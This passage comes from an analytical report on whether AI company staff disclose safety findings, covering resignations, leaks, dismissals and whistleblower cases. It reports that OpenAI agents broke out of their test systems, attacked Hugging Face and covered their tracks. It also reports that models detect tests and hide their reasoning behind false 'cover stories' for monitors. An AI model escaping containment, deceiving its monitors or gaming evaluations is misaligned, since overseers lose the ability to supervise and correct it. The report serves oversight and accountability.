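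Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology safely. Schneider's model would predict this if worried people kept leaving, but we would also see it if most staff had been optimists from the beginning.

Many worried employees have stayed at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees doubted the newest internal models could ever be released safely. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that top researchers had gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI. Brockman, for example, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised.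 After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several of his remaining colleagues endorsed his concerns. More powerful models may be alarming employees faster than the worried ones leave.

### Who decides what researchers may publish

Staff who stay may still find it hard to publish what they learn. Seven current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind has introduced tougher vetting of research papers, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company reportedly holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper deserves publication.

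DeepMind appears to withhold research mainly for commercial reasons. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and competitors built businesses on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. But three former researchers said DeepMind was also reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too.

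A rule against making Gemini look bad could easily hide danger, since almost any risk finding about Gemini would make it look bad. A rule against helping competitors would not necessarily have that effect. Even a temporary delay can leave findings out of date. Anthropic released five major models in the year to February 2026, and at that pace a paper held for six months would describe a model that had already been replaced at least twice.

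Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company considered rigorous debate about risk "crucial". Altman had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI (Fortune (2024)). A junior researcher who knew about that rebuke would think carefully before submitting a paper.

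Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over reports by independent evaluators because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. Exxon let its scientists publish and still misled the public, so freedom to publish does not guarantee honesty. But when a company can veto what both its own researchers and its outside testers publish, the public may have only leaks to rely on.

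### Restricted projects and dismissals

AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to their most advanced models. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A thief or a careless employee could do great harm with them. Anthropic said it had delayed training one recent model to allow for more security.

The same restrictions reduce the number of people who could reveal that a model is dangerous. In the worked example, a random group of six staff had a 56% chance of including someone motivated by safety after two years. If only three randomly chosen staff see the result, the chance falls to 33%. It could fall much further if managers choose the three, because they will prefer people they trust to be discreet. Choosing who joins a restricted project can take an afternoon, far less than the years it takes to change a workforce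 through hiring.

Some people at both companies have suggested keeping the most powerful models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of the models, but outsiders could no longer discover problems by using them. Staff on the project and any testers the company let in would then be almost the only possible witnesses.

Companies also look for leakers and dismiss them. OpenAI's security team has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to work out who leaked to the press. In 2024 the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). On 1 October 2026 it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi quotes the company as saying that they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

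That explanation would fit a leaked product plan as well as a leaked safety test. The dismissals came four weeks after the story about OpenAI's agents and the German wiki, which may be a coincidence. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away source code or details of its security, whatever their motives.

Three dismissals hardly change a workforce of thousands, but they can do more to prevent disclosures than three ordinary resignations. If the employees did leak, the company removed people who had shown they would break its rules, and a single determined person can be the most likely source of a disclosure. The remaining staff also learned that they could be fired for leaking. An evaluator who cannot tell whether the three leaked trade secrets or evidence of danger will probably assume that revealing either would lead to dismissal.

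### What data would settle the question

The evidence for dilution is good, and OpenAI clearly lost many safety researchers in 2024. But nobody has shown that the people who now see risk findings are less willing to disclose them than their predecessors were. An independent body could test this by surveying the same staff every year, as well as recruits before they start and employees as they leave. It would need to ask how dangerous they think the technology is, whether they would report a hidden finding to an outside authority, and whether their work gives them access to unpublished test results.

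Imagine that 400 of a company's 1,000 staff (40%) say they would report a hidden finding. Over the next year, 200 people leave, including 120 of the willing ones, and 800 join, of whom 160 are willing. If nobody who stays changes their mind, the company ends the year with 440 willing staff out of 1,600, or 27.5%. Departures lower the share from 40% to 35%, and recruitment lowers it to 27.5%. If the people who stayed had instead become less willing, the cause of that change would be persuasion or fear rather than who left and who joined.

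Separate results for staff with access to risk findings would be most important, because hiring thousands of indifferent salespeople would not change those results. The survey would also need to guarantee anonymity. Staff who suspect that their employer can trace their answers are unlikely to admit that they would report the company, and those most willing to report it have the most reason to lie.

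Researchers could run an easier test without the companies' help. Hundreds of employees signed the Pacing the Frontier statement under their own names in July 2026, and many gave their job titles. Researchers could compare them each year with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign, to see whether the signers leave sooner. A large gap would be evidence of attrition, though signing only weakly indicates that someone would disclose a finding.

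## What AI company staff have and have not disclosed

Until somebody surveys AI company staff about what they would reveal, the best evidence is what they have revealed so far. Many have given general warnings under their own names, but specific findings have usually become public because anonymous staff leaked them, companies published them, or the victims of an incident spoke first.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

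On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. The post drew more than 115 million views within two days. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his main criticisms, including that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he thought, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

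These are judgements about what colleagues think, which outsiders cannot check as they could a test result. But two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about how worried staff were, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

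Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was the most informative of these statements, because it described the state of Anthropic's own work and came from the person in charge of it. But it included no document or experiment that outsiders could examine.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been there for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to avoid criticising that company. He criticised both companies in the same post, so he probably wasn't trying to hurt Anthropic for OpenAI's benefit.

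In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He reported no wrongdoing at Anthropic, and may have had none to report, although the headline called him a whistleblower.

That admission is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. Coxon had resigned, owned no Anthropic shares and had a very large audience, so he had good reason to mention a scandal if he knew of one. But he had been there only four months and worked on training models, so he might not have heard if a safety team had found something alarming and told few people.

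Coxon's most specific observation was that models recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers had already noticed this behaviour. He did not say in the interview which models or tests he meant.

### David Robinson's essay, and the complaint about missing specifics

Less than a month later, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and handling dangerous abilities, so he was well placed to know whether the public reports left out anything important.

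The passages quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) do not mention any such omission. Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models going rogue during testing, which was already public. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

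Robinson's essay was a general warning, but it was more useful than a bare estimate of the chance of extinction, because a regulator could ask OpenAI which backups it has and an engineer from another industry could judge the answer.

Some readers wanted departing staff to disclose more. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, relays praise for Robinson's practical approach. It also relays a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience state how many shares they own and how many they have sold. After so many open letters from worried former staff, the writer wanted real evidence that AI development must slow down. Publishing shareholdings would help readers judge a person's motives, as it did with Coxon, but would not show whether the warning was correct.

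Platformer complained in 2024 that letters such as "Right to Warn" rarely connect the fears they express to particular products or decisions. It found only one specific allegation in the newspaper interview that accompanied the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

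Contracts give staff a good excuse for leaving out a secret test result, but not for failing to discuss a launch that everyone can see. Robinson did better on this point than the signatories of 2024. Other former OpenAI staff have also criticised the company's visible choices. Steven Adler called the race to build more capable AI a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025), and Caitlin Kalinowski left over the Pentagon contract (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*).

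Confidentiality also makes general warnings hard to interpret. Someone who knows of a terrible result but cannot legally describe it may publish a similar essay to someone who has seen nothing worse than hurried work.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Mills's article of 24 November 2026 is harder to classify. It covers fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that the newest internal models are too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources described a split among insiders. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

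The sources also said that in internal tests, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain. AI companies often monitor a model by having it write out its reasoning before it acts, so that people can catch it planning something forbidden. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people checking it.

If this is true, it is very serious, because it would undermine one of the main ways of supervising these models. But the article's description of the behaviour does not identify a test or give a frequency, so it would fit a model that wrote one cover story in 10,000 attempts as well as one that did so half the time. The number of sources is good evidence that the fear is widespread, but weaker evidence about the behaviour, since many of them may be repeating the same few results.

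OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. In their replies, neither company confirmed or disputed that models hide their reasoning.

The article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a lock-up still prevented the company's staff from selling most of their shares. The lock-up evidently did not stop people at the two companies from describing their fears anonymously, but it may have made Anthropic's staff less willing to disclose the results behind those fears.

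### How particular incidents came out

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives informed the board and told employees at a meeting that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. *The New York Times* revealed the theft in July 2024, citing anonymous sources.

The secret therefore lasted about 15 months after the company told its workforce. If 400 people knew, and the chance of a leak over that time was 50%, each person's yearly chance of leaking would be about 0.14%. This estimate falls between the two for the FBI's forensic tests and has the same flaw, since we know about the theft only because somebody talked. If the assumptions are roughly right, a secret shared by six people would have less than a 2% chance of coming out within two years.

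The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 became public much faster. People at OpenAI were the first to learn that something was wrong. Early that month, agents under test caused an outage by overloading Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI investigated and discovered that the agents had compromised Artifactory, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had also been leaving one another notes there about vulnerabilities they had found. A few days later, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

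Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pieced together most of the later dates:

- 9 July: OpenAI's models begin the attack.
- 13 July: The attack ends.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI admits that its models were responsible.
- 27 July: Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline.
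- 28 July: OpenAI adds that the models also entered four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in three days after it ended. OpenAI admitted its part five days later, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). But by 25 July, people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

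Both accounts can be true, since a security team can find a problem itself and still find it late. But anyone who read only OpenAI's statement would probably have assumed the company caught the problem quickly. The insiders corrected that impression within days, which is the clearest benefit of a leak in this case.

OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Two independent research groups published their own findings the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reports revealed more than Hugging Face could have found in its own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and that a second internal model had used key material they left behind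 to create a new administrator login.

A company cannot easily hide an incident that harms another business. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, its staff had signed no contract with OpenAI, and it had its own customers to inform. Outsiders also helped to expose the German wiki incident, months after it began. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites and then covered their tracks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). When an alarming result stays on the company's own computers, there is no victim to report it and nothing for a security firm to find.

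Companies sometimes publish such results. In the same week, the public learned that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model, which often ignored instructions and had failed the company's own safety tests. This was to OpenAI's credit, but a company loses less by admitting faults in a model it has decided not to sell than in one that millions of people already use.

### The Astra leak and the three dismissals

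On 1 September *The Information* published an article about worries that people could not monitor Astra properly. The article is the closest known example of a leaked finding about a model itself rather than an incident it caused. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

A month later, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they denied leaking to *The Information* and wrote that its article had undermined their own efforts to get several companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. Leaks can therefore set back safety work as well as help it, although the three had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from this one.

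Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said managers told him they were dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been discussing the monitoring problem with people at other companies, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details first.

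OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the evidence.

All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later. By OpenAI's account, it tolerated the general warnings and punished the three only for how they handled information. The three say they were punished for sharing information that their work required them to share.

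The episode matters because talking to an outside auditor is one of the few ways staff can share raw evidence with the company's permission. METR's report on Hugging Face was detailed and came from people who did not work for OpenAI. If employees no longer know how much they may tell an auditor, they will probably say less, and the audits will get worse even if official policy stays the same. The three asked OpenAI to write down clear rules and to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

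Their letter also makes a small disclosure in describing Korbak's work, where it mentions a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of "Astra-class models". This is more specific than the quoted parts of Coxon's or Robinson's warnings, but it may not have been new, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called this kind of monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse.

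### The cases side by side

| Case | What came out | Channel | Delay | Known cost to staff | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Contract terms | Former employee and press | Up to seven years | Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Theft from OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Security incident | Leak | Over a year | None known | OpenAI had told staff but not the public |
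| OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Detail of an incident | Leak | About two weeks | None known | OpenAI published a full report a month later |
| Doubts about monitoring Astra, 2026 | Risk finding | Leak | Unknown | None known for the source | Unclear |
| The German wiki, 2026 | Incident | Leak and outside research | Months | None known | OpenAI began a reporting scheme |
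| Coxon, 2026 | General warning | Resignation post | None | His job and unvested shares | Two senior colleagues agreed |
| Robinson, 2026 | General warning with a proposal | Magazine essay | None | His job | OpenAI described new precautions |
| Fears about unreleased models, 2026 | General warning with findings that outsiders cannot check | Anonymous interviews | Unknown | None known | Both companies described precautions |

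Most staff who spoke under their own names gave general warnings, and most who revealed specific events stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo is the main exception, though he revealed the terms of a contract rather than evidence about a model. Few consequences for leakers are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that leaking is safe, because a company that quietly dismissed a leaker would not announce it, and the leaker might be too frightened to explain.

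All the leaks in the table about specific findings or incidents concern OpenAI. Its staff may be more willing to talk, it may have more to reveal, or reporters may pay it more attention. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

AIWI has collected a larger set of cases, beginning with more than 70 from AI and technology companies. By March 2026, it had published 22 that involved AI safety or leading AI companies. Six are about people who gave their names. The other 16 are anonymous and date from March 2025 to February 2026.

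The people named include Kokotajlo, Haugen and Jack Poulson, who left Google over its Chinese search engine. Timnit Gebru clashed with Google in 2020 over the risks of large language models. Shane Jones, who still works at Microsoft, complained that its image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Lukasz Krupski raised concerns about the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system, and AIWI lists a recall of two million vehicles among the results.

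Anonymous disclosures are often specific. One source revealed that xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the American clearing house for child abuse material. Others described a Meta policy that let chatbots have sensual conversations with children, or said that the time spent on safety tests of flagship models had shrunk from months to days. Another alleged that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model for public benchmarks instead of the one people could use.

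In these cases, staff revealed more than general fears. But most of the cases are about present harms, broken promises or a lack of resources, and AIWI's summary includes no leaked test showing that a model could help cause a catastrophe. Staff may find it easier to disclose a child-safety failure because the law on it is clearer and outside records can confirm their account. They may also have had fewer catastrophic findings to disclose, since models were less capable then.

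OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. xAI's figure is surprising given how few safety staff it had, and suggests that a small safety team does not prevent leaks. Members of xAI's safety team had raised one of the problems internally, and according to AIWI, nobody acted on it.

AIWI used public information, did not ask the companies to confirm it, and invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse the final versions, so the collection probably favours the whistleblowers. AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. The collection would also have missed any complaint that changed nothing and attracted no attention.

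The collection also gives no rate of retaliation. AIWI says only that outcomes varied and that many whistleblowers stayed in the field or founded non-profits. Jones kept his job, while according to HeraldNet, the OpenAI safety executive Ryan Beiermeister lost hers after complaining, though OpenAI gave a different reason. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample and exactly three involved retaliation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

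### Secrets that leave no record

Neither AIWI nor anyone else can count the findings that never became public. Suppose outsiders know of ten risk findings that AI companies tried to hide. Those ten would be 83% of the total if there were 12, but only 1% if there were 1,000. The known cases would look the same either way, so nobody can work out the rate of concealment by studying them, however closely.

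The known delays are misleading for a similar reason, because they exclude findings that are still hidden. OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack became public within two weeks, but if a finding hidden since 2024 emerges in 2040, the delay will be 16 years. Johns-Manville's longest secrets lasted about half a century. OpenAI is barely a decade old, so AI companies have not existed long enough for a delay of that length.

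The lack of leaked evidence that a particular model could cause a catastrophe is also ambiguous. Companies might hide such evidence well, they might publish it themselves, or it might not exist. Coxon's statement about Anthropic slightly favours the last two explanations for that company. Sources' accounts of models writing cover stories make it slightly more likely that companies are hiding evidence.

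For incidents that leave traces outside a company, researchers could estimate how many remain secret with a method that biologists use to count fish. Biologists mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If staff leaked eight incidents, and outside investigators working separately found ten, including four of the same ones, staff would have leaked 40% of the incidents that the investigators found. If staff also leaked 40% of all incidents, there would be 20 in total. Staff and investigators would together have revealed 14, leaving six that nobody outside the company knows about.

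The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but they often are not. When investigators use a leak to decide where to look, the two searches overlap more and the estimated total is too low. The method also fails for test results that exist only on a company's own computers, because investigators cannot find them.

An agency with the legal power to demand records could better estimate how many incidents become public. The US Federal Trade Commission began a broad investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic in September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Straits Times. If such an agency drew 200 internal incident reports at random and found that 30 were already public, it could estimate that about 15% of internally reported incidents become public. It would still miss any finding that staff never wrote down, and managers who expected a demand for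 records might encourage staff to write down less.
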